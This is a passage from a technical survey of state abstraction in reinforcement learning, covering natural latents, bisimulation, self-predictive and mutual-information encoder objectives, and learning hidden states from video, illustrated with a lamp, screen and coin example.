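- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines $\Lambda$. For example, any small patch in a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's color.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for widely separated regions of the gas. Each region is enough to determine the temperature, and the regions' detailed states are otherwise unrelated.

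Their main theorem is that a variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. With two parts, a redundant variable $\Lambda'$ equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given a mediator $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, and so are these two functions. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so $\Lambda$ must fix the value of $\Lambda'$. A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediator, which makes it the minimal one, and any two natural latents determine each other. The converse also holds. Each part trivially mediates between itself and the other, so a mediator that is a function of every mediator must be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, and therefore satisfies redundancy.

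Suppose the agent sees the room as a picture in which every patch shows the lamp, the screen and the coin. Each patch has its own pixel noise, which never hides them. The natural latent over the patches is the combination of all three variables, which has eight possible values. Unlike next-step prediction, it keeps the coin, because a single frame doesn't show that the coin is about to be tossed again while the lamp will stay as it is.

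The parts can also be two successive frames, each treated as a whole. If the agent leaves the lamp alone, each frame shows the lamp's state, but the two screen values still share 0.531 bits given that state, so the lamp fails mediation. Adding the first frame's screen value to the latent restores mediation, but redundancy then fails because the second frame leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that value. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly, so none exists here.

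However, the theorems allow for small errors. If the frames are ten steps apart, the screen values share only about 0.008 bits of information, and the lamp is very nearly a natural latent. This approximate latent gives the right partition for task A and the wrong one for task B. Whether the lamp is an approximate latent also depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent flips the lamp at random between two distant frames, the lamp's state in one frame gives no information about its state in the other.

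If the two parts are the whole past, including the present, and the whole future, then any natural latent coincides with the causal state. The past determines the causal state, which mediates between past and future, so by the theorem above the causal state determines any natural latent. The natural latent is also a function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so it determines the causal state. A natural latent therefore exists exactly when the future alone determines the causal state.

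Shalizi and Crutchfield derive the same condition in terms of memory. The information shared by the past and future is at most the entropy of the causal state, and equals it only if the future reveals that state with certainty. In a process that repeats with period $p$, both quantities equal $\log_2 p$ bits. For the screen, the entropy is 1 bit, but the shared information is only 0.531 bits.

### Observations as labels

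None of these definitions involves reward, so comparing them with bisimulation requires an assumption about how reward relates to observations. We assume the reward is a function of the observation, $R(s) = \rho(o(s))$, where $o(s)$ is what the agent observes in state $s$. We call the version of bisimulation that compares observations instead of rewards an observation bisimulation.

If $s$ and $t$ are related by such an observation bisimulation, then

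$$o(s) = o(t) \;\Rightarrow\; R(s) = \rho(o(s)) = \rho(o(t)) = R(t).$$

Both definitions put the same condition on transitions, and equal observations imply equal rewards. Every observation bisimulation is therefore also a reward bisimulation, so the coarsest observation bisimulation is at least as fine as the coarsest reward bisimulation. If $\rho$ gives a different reward to every observation, equal rewards also imply equal observations, so the two definitions impose the same conditions and give the same partition.

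Observation bisimulation thus works for every task whose reward depends only on the observation. No coarser partition works for all of them, because one of these tasks gives every observation a different reward and so requires every distinction the partition makes. For a single task, the observation partition may be much finer than necessary. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the first claim. An encoder that is a homomorphism remains one after a uniform change to the type of system, such as converting each observation into a reward.

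In the lamp example, observation bisimulation keeps all eight states apart, but grouping states by predictions of the next observation gives only four classes. The difference comes from the coin, because its current value is part of the current observation but has no effect on the next one.

The difference matters in task C, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the coin shows heads. The four classes merge heads with tails, so they don't determine the current reward. They don't satisfy the $Q^*$ rule either, because both actions have value 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails. They are still enough for choosing actions, because only the term for later rewards in the Bellman equation differs between actions, and when observations reveal the whole state, the probabilities of the next observation determine that term. The four classes therefore support an optimal policy for every task whose reward depends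 on the observation.

Even this gap disappears if each action instead gives the reward of the state it leads to. In task C, the expected reward of any action is then 0.5 in every state. In general, two states with the same next-observation probabilities have the same expected rewards and the same probability of entering any class, so the four classes form a bisimulation for every such task. So whether next-step prediction keeps enough information to recover action values can depend on whether the reward comes before or after the transition.

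### Comparing trajectories

The predictive-state approach compares states by the probabilities of whole sequences, while bisimulation compares them one step at a time. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) examine how the two approaches relate in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They call two states trajectory equivalent if every action sequence fixed in advance gives the same probabilities for what follows from either state. This is a version of what computer scientists call trace equivalence. How it compares with bisimulation depends on what the trajectories record.

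| What a trajectory records | Trace equivalence compared with bisimulation |
|---|---|
| Rewards and the exact states | Finer |
| Rewards and each state's reward class | Coarser |
| Rewards and observations, starting from a belief in a POMDP | Equal to strong belief bisimulation, finer than the weak version |

When trajectories record exact states, trace equivalence makes distinctions that don't matter. In task A, "on, 0" and "on, 1" are bisimilar, but they lead to screen values with different probabilities, so their trajectories differ. Even two identical copies of an environment would count as different if their states had different names.

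When the observations record less, states with different dynamics can become trace equivalent. Suppose the agent sees only whether each state brings a reward. From state $s$ it enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Going left wins in room 1, and going right wins in room 2. From state $t$ it always enters room 3, where either action wins half the time. The only reward is a reward of 1 in the state that follows a win. Whatever actions the agent fixes in advance, it wins with probability 0.5 from both $s$ and $t$, so the two are trace equivalent.

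As in the earlier bet on a coin, an agent that sees where it is can always win from $s$ but only half the time from $t$, so the two states aren't bisimilar. With the prize two steps away and a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal value is 0.25 for $s$ and 0.125 for $t$. Castro and colleagues' counterexample has only one action, so its two states have the same optimal value even though they aren't bisimilar.

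Castro and colleagues also show how to turn the coarser relation into bisimulation. Their procedure groups the states by reward, compares trajectories of groups, uses the resulting classes as new groups, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the example, going left wins with probability 1 in room 1, 0 in room 2 and 0.5 in room 3, so the first round separates the rooms. The second round separates $s$ from $t$ because their trajectories pass through different groups. The final partition is exactly bisimulation, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for every environment. They suggest that an agent could approximate the procedure from sampled trajectories without knowing the transition probabilities, though they don't test this.

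Bisimulation between beliefs in a POMDP has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires that two equivalent beliefs remain equivalent after the same action and observation. The weak version requires only equal probabilities for the next observation and, separately, for the next class of beliefs. Suppose an agent at one starting point sees red and then hears a bell, or sees blue and then hears a horn, each with probability 0.5. At a second starting point, red comes before the horn and blue before the bell. The weak version treats the two starting points as equivalent because each color and each later sound has probability 0.5 from both. Trace equivalence distinguishes them because "red, bell" has probability 0.5 from the first and 0 from the second.

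The strong version always agrees with trace equivalence, because a given belief, action and observation lead to only one updated belief, which leaves no hidden branching for bisimulation to distinguish. The three rooms show why this is appropriate. If they all look alike, an agent that starts in $s$ doesn't know whether it is in room 1 or room 2. It can win only half the time, as it would in room 3, so merging $s$ with $t$ doesn't make it win less often. As Castro and colleagues point out, the trajectories in this case are the tests of predictive state representations. Two histories that give every test the same probability are therefore strongly bisimilar, provided the observations include the reward.

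### From predicting observations to optimal values

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) connects these ideas to the encoders that researchers train in practice. It states each requirement as a condition on the abstract state $z = \phi(h)$, where $h$ is the history, or the state in an MDP.

| Condition | What $z$ and the action must determine |
|---|---|
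| Reward prediction | The expected reward |
| Self-prediction | The probabilities of the next abstract state |
| Observation prediction | The probabilities of the next observation |
| Recurrent update | The next abstract state, once the next observation is known |

An observation-predictive abstraction $\phi_O$ satisfies reward prediction, observation prediction and the recurrent update. A self-predictive abstraction $\phi_L$ satisfies reward prediction and self-prediction, which Ni and colleagues prove equivalent to model irrelevance. They then extend the ordering of abstractions from MDPs to histories:

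$$\phi_O \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_L \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_{Q^*}.$$

Any encoder that meets the requirements for one of these abstractions also meets those for the abstractions to its right. The first implication holds because the next abstract state is a function of $z$, the action and the next observation $o'$. Since $z$ and the action determine the probabilities of $o'$, they also determine the probabilities of the next abstract state. The second is the earlier result that a bisimulation preserves optimal action values.

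Neither implication can be reversed. In task A, the lamp encoder predicts the reward and its own next value, but it can't predict the screen. With a discount factor of 0.5, an encoder that merges the earlier states "now" and "later" satisfies the $Q^*$ rule, but it can't predict the reward, so it isn't self-predictive.

The recurrent update is necessary in a POMDP. The two starting points with the colors and sounds give the same predictions for the next observation but not for the next two, so an encoder that only had to predict the next observation could merge them. The recurrent update prevents this, because seeing red would then have to lead to the same abstract state from both, although a bell follows in one case and a horn in the other. Causal states have this update property automatically. Ni and colleagues prove that in an MDP, correct predictions one step ahead imply correct predictions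 at every later step.

Many practical methods train an encoder to reconstruct the current observation rather than predict the next one. In an MDP, an encoder that can do this meets all the other conditions, because it has kept the whole state. In the lamp example, the encoder needs all eight states to reconstruct observations but only four to predict them.

Self-prediction on its own is a weak requirement. An encoder that maps every history to the same abstract state satisfies it, because the next abstract state is always that one. In the lamp example, an encoder can keep any subset of the lamp, screen and coin, including none or all three, and we can still predict the probabilities of its next output, so choosing which variables to keep requires another criterion.

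Reward prediction is the usual addition, but Ni and colleagues prove that correct optimal action values serve equally well. If an encoder is self-predictive and $Q(\phi(h),a) = Q^*(h,a)$ for every history and action, one can recover the expected reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a) \max_b Q(z',b).$$

For the lamp encoder in task A with the lamp on, "leave" gives $2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and "flip" gives $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, both equal to the actual reward. Together, the two conditions therefore amount to a model-irrelevance abstraction. An agent that already learns action values can add self-prediction as its only extra training goal, without a separate reward model.

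### How the three kinds of encoder performed

Ni and colleagues turned this result into a simple algorithm. They added one loss to an ordinary method for learning action values. This loss compares the predicted next abstract state with the encoder's output at the next step. Removing the loss leaves an encoder trained only for $Q^*$, and replacing it with a loss for predicting the next observation trains an observation-predictive encoder. The rest of the learning method stays the same, so differences in performance should come from the representation.

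The constant encoder makes the self-prediction loss zero, so training can collapse to it. A common precaution, called stop-gradient, adjusts the encoder to improve its prediction but not to make the target easier to predict. Ni and colleagues prove that stop-gradient prevents this collapse for linear encoders under idealized continuous training. In simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, networks with 50-dimensional abstract states used fewer independent dimensions and earned lower returns when trained without stop-gradient.

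Another weakness of the squared-error version of the loss is that it trains the model to predict only the average next abstract state, so the model can't distinguish a certain 0 from an even chance of $-1$ or $1$. This makes no difference in deterministic environments, and the standard MuJoCo tasks are nearly deterministic. On those tasks, except for the humanoid robot, which has the most observation dimensions, self-prediction learned much faster than the $Q^*$-only baseline. It also equaled or beat a more complex method that learns a reward model and plans three steps ahead.

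Another experiment used 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent sees only part of a small grid world and is rewarded only on success. Self-prediction clearly outperformed the $Q^*$-only baseline on average, and observation prediction did better still. Ni and colleagues had expected this order because the observations are deterministic, noise-free and only moderately large. When rewards are rare, observations also provide something to learn from at every step. Training the encoder together with the action values worked at least as well as training it separately to predict rewards, and much better for self-prediction.

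The ranking changed when Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the MuJoCo observations. As the noise grew, observation prediction got worse much faster than self-prediction. The $Q^*$-only encoder did worse than both, which surprised them because that encoder doesn't have to predict the noise. With 128 noise dimensions, every method did badly on the four-legged Ant robot.

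This result is better evidence about training than about which states the rules merge. The added noise was independent, like the coin, so the coarsest observation-predictive and self-predictive abstractions both drop it. The observation-predictive network probably did worse because it still had to predict the noise, even though its ideal encoder didn't need to store it. If the noise persisted, like the screen in task A, the ideal encoders would differ too. An observation-predictive encoder would have to store the noise, which is a particular disadvantage if the encoder's size is limited, while a self-predictive encoder could leave it out.

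## Which information about past and future is enough for control

Self-prediction alone permits an encoder that maps every state to the same output. Maximizing mutual information rules this encoder out, because a constant carries no information about anything, and it doesn't require a reward. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked whether encoders trained this way keep what an optimal policy needs. Let $Z$ be the encoder's output for the current state, $A$ the action and $Z'$ the output at the next step. They study three objectives, all closely related to ones already in use:

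| Objective | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(Z'; Z, A)$ | How much the current output and the action reveal about the next output |
| State-only information | $I(Z'; Z)$ | How much the current output alone reveals about the next output |
| Inverse information | $I(A; Z' \mid Z)$ | How much the next output reveals about the action, once the current output is known |

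### Sufficient for which rewards?

The encoder learns before anyone specifies a task, so it has to serve many possible rewards. Rakelly and colleagues call it $Q^*$-sufficient for a set of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ if

$$\phi(s) = \phi(t) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*_r(s,a) = Q^*_r(t,a) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every action } a.$$

With a single reward function, this is $Q^*$-irrelevance, so Q-learning on the encoder's output still finds an optimal policy. An objective is sufficient only if every encoder that maximizes it is sufficient. The analysis assumes that the data cover all states and that training reaches the maximum exactly. An objective that fails under these conditions can't be relied on when the data miss some states or training falls short of the maximum.

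It matters that the definition uses $Q^*$, because preserving $V^*$ alone is not enough to choose the right action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moves one step left or right along a line toward a goal. The optimal value depends only on the distance to the goal, so an encoder that outputs this distance preserves $V^*$. But it merges a goal one step to the left with a goal one step to the right, which need opposite actions. In simulated tasks where a robot arm moves cubes, policies that used a goal encoding learned from values succeeded much less often than policies that learned their own encoding, even though the learned values rose reliably toward the goal.

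### Why forward information is enough

Encoding a state can lose information but never add any, so

$$I(Z'; Z, A) \;\le\; I(S'; Z, A) \;\le\; I(S'; S, A),$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the full current and next states. An encoder that merges nothing reaches the upper limit, so every maximizer must reach it too, and both inequalities become equalities. The second equality means that once $Z$ and $A$ are known, the rest of the current state says nothing more about the next state. Two merged states therefore lead to each next state with the same probability under every action. All later rewards depend on the present only through the next state, so their expected sum is also the same from both, whatever the reward function.

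In the lamp example with random actions, the maximum is 1.531 bits, with 1 from the lamp and 0.531 from the screen. An encoder can drop the coin without loss, but it has to keep the screen even in task A. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the objective retains everything predictable, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

The proof counts rewards from the next state onward and assumes that they depend only on the state. Rakelly and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail if a reward also depends on the action. Suppose a task D gives a reward of 1 for flipping the lamp when the coin shows heads and for leaving it alone when the coin shows tails. An agent that sees the coin earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 2, while an agent whose encoder dropped the coin is right half the time, for a return of 1. *IMWM* (2026) similarly notes that encoders that keep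 only what they need to predict the next state can discard features that affect the reward but not the transitions.

The preprint conjectured that the smallest encoder that maximizes forward information is also the smallest that suffices for every reward, and the conference version left the question open. A simple example shows that the conjecture is false if rewards count from the next state onward. Suppose the state records only the agent's last action. The current state then has no effect on anything later, so a constant encoder suffices for every reward. But a constant encoder has zero forward information, while one that reports the state has 1 bit under random actions. Maximizing forward information therefore requires the encoder to keep the state because it is predictable, even though it doesn't help predict anything later.

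Predicting the next observation instead of the encoder's next output avoids this problem. The action alone then predicts the indicator, and a constant encoder reaches the maximum. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) maximizes a multi-step version of this quantity, $I(Z_t, A_{t:t+h};\, O_{t+h})$, and also trains the model to predict rewards.

### What goes wrong without the action

State-only information is not sufficient. The counterexample has four states and two actions. Rakelly (2022), in an article of the same name, presents it as a car that reaches a city by turning left and then right, or right and then left. One map that fits this description is:

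| Place | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | West road | East road |
| West road | Start | City |
| East road | City | Start |
| City | West road | East road |

A car that turns at random visits all four places equally often. The next place has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current place reduces this to 1 bit, so the state-only information is 1 bit. Merging the two roads lowers the entropy of the next output to 1.5 bits, and its entropy given the current output to 0.5 bits. The difference is still 1 bit, so the merged encoder also maximizes the objective. Forward information falls from 2 bits to 1, which reveals the loss.

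On the merged road, the agent can't tell which way to turn. Rakelly and colleagues ran value iteration on the merged states, and the resulting policy earned 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0. On this map, the agent could still follow a good route using only the merged states, by always turning left at the start and in the city and right on the road. But planning can't find this route because both turns at the start seem to lead to the same place. Jong and Stone's example with the rich and poor states fails for the same reason.

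The objective does suffice when both the environment and the policy that collected the data are deterministic. The current state then determines the action, so leaving out the action loses no information.

### What goes wrong when only actions matter

Inverse information favors features that the agent can influence, so it fails when the reward also depends on something else. In Rakelly's example, a car approaches a traffic light and can stop or go. Suppose the next state shows both what the car did and whether that was legal, and only legal behavior brings a reward. An encoder that merges "approaching red" with "approaching green" still maximizes inverse information, because the next state shows whether the car stopped. But the agent can't tell which action is legal, and again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

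Requiring the encoder to predict the current reward as well doesn't help it distinguish the two approach states, because neither has produced a reward yet.

Reward prediction does help in task B. The lamp encoder maximizes inverse information because comparing the lamp before and after an action shows whether the agent flipped it. But this encoder isn't sufficient for the task. An encoder that must also predict the current reward has to keep the screen. This helps because the reward in task B reveals the missing feature before the agent acts, while at the traffic light it does so only afterward.

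Models that infer actions from states several steps apart have guarantees under further assumptions, such as finitely many states. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step model with continuous states and does not claim those guarantees.

### Catching fruit from pixels

Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on a video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an encoder can maximize inverse information without representing the fruit. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper, so under random play its current state doesn't help predict its next one. An encoder can therefore maximize state-only information without representing the gripper.

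For each game they collected 50,000 transitions with a random policy and trained an encoder on them. They then froze the encoder and trained an agent on its output, with five runs per experiment. They also trained networks to recover the true positions from the encoder's output. The table shows the errors for the feature that is at risk according to theory, with a plain background and with ten colored circles that change randomly at every step.

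| Feature | Background | Error with forward information | Error with the insufficient objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Plain | 0.10 | 0.37 (inverse) |
| Fruit | Circles | 0.14 | 0.47 (inverse) |
| Gripper | Plain | 0.30 | 0.46 (state-only) |
| Gripper | Circles | 0.25 | 0.50 (state-only) |

For the gripper, an error of 0.46 is about what guessing would give. The agents' scores followed the same pattern. With the inverse encoder, agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. With the state-only encoder, agents did little better than moving under the fruit and opening or closing the gripper at random. The gaps were larger with the circles, where agents trained directly on the images also did badly.

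The inverse encoder's failure depends partly on the setup. An encoder that keeps the whole image also maximizes inverse information, so Rakelly and colleagues penalized the inverse encoder for the information it kept, making the penalty as strong as they could without worsening its action predictions. The state-only encoder lost the gripper even without this penalty. Rakelly and colleagues conclude only that an insufficient objective can hurt an agent.

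In a further test, agents learned $Q^*$ from its known values instead of from rewards. Agents with insufficient encoders still played worse, although their average error in $Q^*$ was about the same. A small error in a few states can change which action looks best.

Forward information still produced a useful encoder when the background circles moved smoothly around the screen. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that with a more complex background and a network of limited capacity, the encoder might represent the background and leave out the fruit.

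### An encoder with one bit

The lamp example shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder can output only one bit, and the data come from an agent that leaves or flips the lamp with equal probability. The candidates for that bit are the lamp, the screen, the coin, and whether the lamp and screen match. The last column of the table is for an unreliable switch that reverses the effect of each action with probability 0.2.

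| Output | State-only information | Forward information, reliable switch | Forward information, unreliable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Screen | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Match | 0 | 0.531 | 0.173 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without action labels, the lamp's next value looks like a coin toss, so the encoder keeps the screen. More capacity might not help, because the screen contains all the information that one state carries about the next. In task A, an agent that sees only the screen has an average value of 1, compared with 1.5 for an agent that sees the lamp.

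With action labels and a reliable switch, the lamp's next value is certain, so the lamp carries a full bit of information, more than the screen. With the unreliable switch, the lamp and the action together leave $H(0.2) = 0.722$ bits of uncertainty, so the lamp carries only 0.278 bits, and the screen again carries more. In general, the lamp carries more information than the screen only if the switch fails with probability below 0.1, the probability that the screen changes. But the unreliable switch is still useful for control. In task A, an agent that sees the lamp can have it on 80% of the time after its first action and averages 1.3, while an agent that sees only the screen still averages 1.

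This is consistent with the proof, which applies only when the encoder reaches the maximum of 0.809 bits. A two-bit encoder would reach it by keeping both lamp and screen, but a one-bit encoder can't. With one bit, the objective ranks features by how predictable they are, and the most predictable feature may not be the useful one. In task B, the objective selects the wrong encoder even with the reliable switch, because the match encoder, which is all the agent needs, has barely half the lamp's score.

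Inverse information would select the lamp with either switch, because the screen carries no information about the action. That choice is right for task A but wrong for task B.

### Backgrounds that never change

A feature that stays fixed throughout an episode is even easier to predict than the screen. If a poster that differs from room to room replaces the screen, the poster carries a full bit of information about its own future. The lamp carries at most as much, and less if the switch ever fails.

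Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found this problem in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. Their baseline maximizes a form of state-only information by learning to tell a later state of the same game from states of other games. Each game has its own maze, so the encoder could do this almost perfectly from the walls, and its output said little about progress toward the solution. They therefore added comparisons with other moments of the same game, where the walls are no help. If $X$ is the current state, $X_+$ a later one and $C$ the fixed context, the ideal version of this method maximizes a lower bound on

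$$I(X; X_+ \mid C) = I(X; X_+) - I(X_+; C).$$

The equation holds when the current state reveals the context, as it does in Sokoban. With the new encoder, an agent that always moved to the neighboring state closest to the goal solved every scrambled Rubik's Cube in the test without search. It took about 400 moves on average. Discarding the walls is less risky here than elsewhere, because the agent already knows the rules and can work out where each move leads. The correction removes only what stays fixed, so a screen that changes from time to time would still count as information about the future.

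Action labels don't always solve the problem either. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on videos of real robot arms in which the room, lighting and objects changed between episodes. The model received the arm's actions and had to predict the encoder's next output, while a regularizer kept the outputs spread out. They prove that the prediction error can't fall below the variation left in the next output once the full state and the action are known. The background has no such variation, so an encoder that reads only the background allows zero error, and it can satisfy the regularizer too. An arm that responded perfectly to its actions would also allow zero error, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps the arm or the background, but in training it kept the background.

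The resulting model made almost no use of the actions. Substituting those of another episode changed its predictions by about 1%. Zhang and colleagues scored its plans on a scale where 0 means not moving the arm and 100 means following the expert's path. The score ended at −81 without an extra loss term, and was about 31 with a term that required the encoder's outputs to reveal the action. The prediction loss measures squared error, not bits, so the result doesn't directly test forward information, but it shows that a predictive objective can lose the controllable part of the scene even when the data include actions.

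The added term has the same weakness as inverse information. Zhang and colleagues reanalyze an experiment by Sobal and colleagues on images with three dots, one of them stationary and one controlled by the agent. The predictive encoder located the stationary dot with an error of 0.066, but its error on the controlled dot was 0.277, worse than the chance level of 0.235. An encoder trained to infer actions did the opposite, with an error of 0.272 on the stationary dot and 0.035 on the controlled one.

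### When the information is available but not learned

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the encoder receives the full state. *Observations Meet Actions* shows that when part of the situation is hidden, an encoder can keep all the information in the observations and still not support the best policy for the hidden context, because the observations may leave that context uncertain.

Training may also fail to reach the maximum that the proof assumes. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built images from four known variables and a prominent distractor. A linear readout of the images could recover about 85% of the variables' variance. A model trained to predict a single value that depended on them kept only 10% in its learned state, while one trained to predict all four kept 76.5%. In another environment, a model trained only to predict the next token never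 learned a hidden coefficient that governed the sequence. Using the coefficient would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a separate prediction target, the same kind of model learned it from the same data in the same number of steps.

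## Learning states from video without actions

A video of the lamp, the screen and the coin shows what changed, but not which actions anyone took or what reward they received. In the one-bit calculation, an encoder without action labels kept the screen and lost the lamp. Misra and colleagues prove that an encoder trained on video can recover the states an agent needs when the noise is independent from one frame to the next, but that in general it can't when the noise persists.

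### Hidden states behind the images

The setting is a Block MDP, in which the environment has a finite set of hidden states and the agent sees only observations, such as images. There may be infinitely many possible observations. Each hidden state $s$ produces observations at random from its own distribution $q(x \mid s)$, and no observation can come from two different states. The observations therefore fall into blocks, one for each state, and a true decoder $\phi^*$, which the agent doesn't know, maps every observation to its state.

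A plain Block MDP allows only independent noise. In the version with exogenous noise, the hidden state has two parts, the agent's own state $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$, which evolve separately:

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

Every observation still determines both $s$ and $\xi$. The reward doesn't depend on $\xi$, so the aim is to decode $s$ and ignore $\xi$, which may have far more possible values.

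The lamp example fits both models. As a plain Block MDP, it has four hidden states, one for each combination of lamp and screen, and the coin is noise in the image. With task A, it is also an exogenous Block MDP, with the lamp as the agent's state and the screen as the exogenous part. The four states are the classes that predict the next observation, while the lamp's two states are the bisimulation classes of task A. To merge the four states into these two, a learner has to find out that the screen belongs to $\xi$.

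### Three ways to train on video

Misra and colleagues study three common methods. Each trains an encoder $\phi$ that maps a frame to one of a limited number of codes.

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the frame $x$ from its code $\phi(x)$. Forward modeling has to predict the frame $k$ steps later from $\phi(x)$ and $k$. Temporal contrastive learning has an easier task. It receives $\phi(x)$, $k$ and a second frame $x'$, and has to tell whether $x'$ really came $k$ steps after $x$ or was picked from another video. If both cases are equally common, the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is

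$$\frac{P(x' \mid x, k)}{P(x' \mid x, k) + \rho(x')},$$

where $\rho(x')$ is how often $x'$ occurs in the videos overall.

After this training the encoder is frozen. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm for small MDPs then interacts with the environment, taking actions and receiving rewards, with the codes as its only observations.

### When video is enough

For plain Block MDPs, Misra and colleagues prove that forward modeling and contrastive learning recover the hidden states. They leave the autoencoder as an open question. The proof needs four assumptions:

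- The videos cover the environment. Any state that an agent could reach at a given step appears at that step in at least a fraction $\eta$ of the videos. The people in the videos needn't be good at the task or even be attempting it.
- Those people ignore the noise, so their actions depend only on the hidden state. A player doesn't turn left because leaves are moving in the background.
- The networks are flexible enough to represent the best possible prediction.
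- Different hidden states have different futures. For forward modeling, the margin $\beta_{\text{for}}$ is the smallest total variation distance between the future frames of any two states, and it must be above zero. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.

With $n$ videos of $H$ steps and $|S|$ hidden states, the encoder then decodes each state correctly, up to a relabeling, with probability at least

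$$1 - \frac{4|S|^3H^2}{\eta^2 \beta_{\text{for}}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,|\Phi|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Phi|$ are the numbers of candidate prediction models and encoders, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With enough videos, the policy learned from the codes is nearly optimal. The number of episodes the agent needs afterwards doesn't depend on how many encoders there were to choose from, because the videos have already settled that choice.

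The margin depends on how the people in the videos behave. Suppose the videos are two frames long and begin in a random state, and someone flips the lamp with probability 0.1 at each step. Any two of the four hidden states then have next-frame distributions 0.8 apart, so $\beta_{\text{for}} = 0.8$. If the person flips the lamp with probability 0.5, as in the one-bit calculation, the margin is zero. That the lamp matters then can't be learned from any amount of this video, even though acting at random gives perfect coverage.

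The guarantee describes how the required number of videos grows, and its constants are very large. With $\eta = 0.25$, a margin of 0.8 and a logarithmic term equal to 20, the formula requires about 84 trillion two-frame videos to ensure 99% accuracy.

Contrastive learning has the same guarantee with its own margin $\beta_{\text{temp}}$, which is half the average difference between the best estimates for two states. Misra and colleagues prove that

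$$\frac{\eta^2}{4H^2}\,\beta_{\text{for}} \;\le\; \beta_{\text{temp}} \;\le\; \beta_{\text{for}}.$$

In the example, $\beta_{\text{temp}}$ is about 0.18, so forward modeling separates the states more clearly than contrastive learning. But forward modeling requires predicting whole images, while contrastive learning requires only a yes-or-no prediction and can use a simpler model. Either method may need fewer videos in practice.

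In the lamp example, the encoder recovers all four hidden states by the theorem, so it keeps the screen even for task A. One could always treat the whole background as part of the state, but each two-valued background feature doubles $|S|$.

### A wall of mazes

Misra and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an image of $N \times N$ identical mazes, where the agent moves through one maze and other agents move through the rest. Without action labels, nothing in the video shows which maze the agent controls, so an encoder has to represent the position in every maze. A $3 \times 3$ grid of mazes with 20 positions each has 512 billion combinations of positions, although the agent needs only 20 states.

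Video of the lamp and the screen may not reveal which one the actions control. If someone flips the lamp with probability 0.1, it changes as often as the screen does. Suppose that in a second room, the actions switch the screen and the lamp changes by itself. Videos from the two rooms have identical statistics, so any training method produces the same encoder for both. A one-bit encoder therefore fails to capture the controllable feature in at least one room. Two bits are enough here, but the number of codes doubles with each additional feature that might be the controllable one.

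The formal lower bound uses $d$ such bits, and the agent controls one of them. All $2^d$ combinations are equally likely at the start. The agent acts once and earns a reward of 1 only if its action equals the current value of the bit it controls. There are $d$ versions of this environment, one for each bit the agent might control, and all produce the same videos.

Suppose the encoder has $2^{d-1}$ codes, half as many as there are combinations. In each version, the best policy turns a code into a guess about the controlled bit. Together, the guesses from all $d$ versions give one combination per code, so they can all be right for at most half of the combinations. The $d$ error rates therefore add up to at least $1/2$, and in some version the agent errs with probability at least $1/(2d)$. With 25 bits, an encoder with 17 million codes still loses at least 0.02 in one of the versions. Neither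 more video nor more practice episodes with the frozen codes would help. An agent that also learns from actions can solve every version with polynomially many samples.

By rate-distortion theory, the encoder still needs many codes even if we tolerate losses larger than 0.02. To keep the error rate at or below 10% in every version, it needs at least $1 - H(0.1) = 0.531$ bits for each bit in the image. For a 100-bit image that is 53 bits, or about $10^{16}$ codes, whereas an agent that knew which bit was its own would need only two.

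The theorem applies only if the encoder is compact, meaning it has few codes, and stays frozen. It doesn't cover a neural network that outputs all 100 bits as a vector, because that network has $2^{100}$ possible outputs. With such an encoder, the later learning algorithm has to find the right bit, which it may do quickly if it can examine the bits one by one. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that retrains its encoder after trying some actions.

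Learning can be impossible even without persistent noise. If every bit in the construction changes with probability 0.5, the environment is a plain Block MDP, but the margin is zero and the states still can't be learned. Misra and colleagues also expect that learning can sometimes succeed despite persistent noise. A compact encoder should capture the agent's state if it predicts the next frame better than any other summary of the same length, as may happen when the agent's own movement changes the whole view.

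### Diamonds across the screen

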